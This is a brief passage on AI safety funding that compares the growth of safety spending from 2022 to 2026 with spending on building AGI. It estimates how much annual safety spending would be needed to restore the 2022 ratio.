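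Safety spending grew between 4 and 17 times from 2022 to 2026, while spending on building AGI grew between 16 and 73 times. Relative to spending on building AGI, safety spending therefore either stayed about the same or fell, possibly to as little as about a twentieth of its 2022 level. The middle of the ranges suggests a fall to about a quarter. As a share of world output, safety spending rose from 0.00015% to between 0.0008% and 0.002%.

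If spending on building AGI in 2026 is about $140 billion, the middle of its range, returning to the 2022 ratio would take $5 billion to $8 billion a year in safety spending. That is at least twice what safety spending would total if every donor carried out its plans for 2026.
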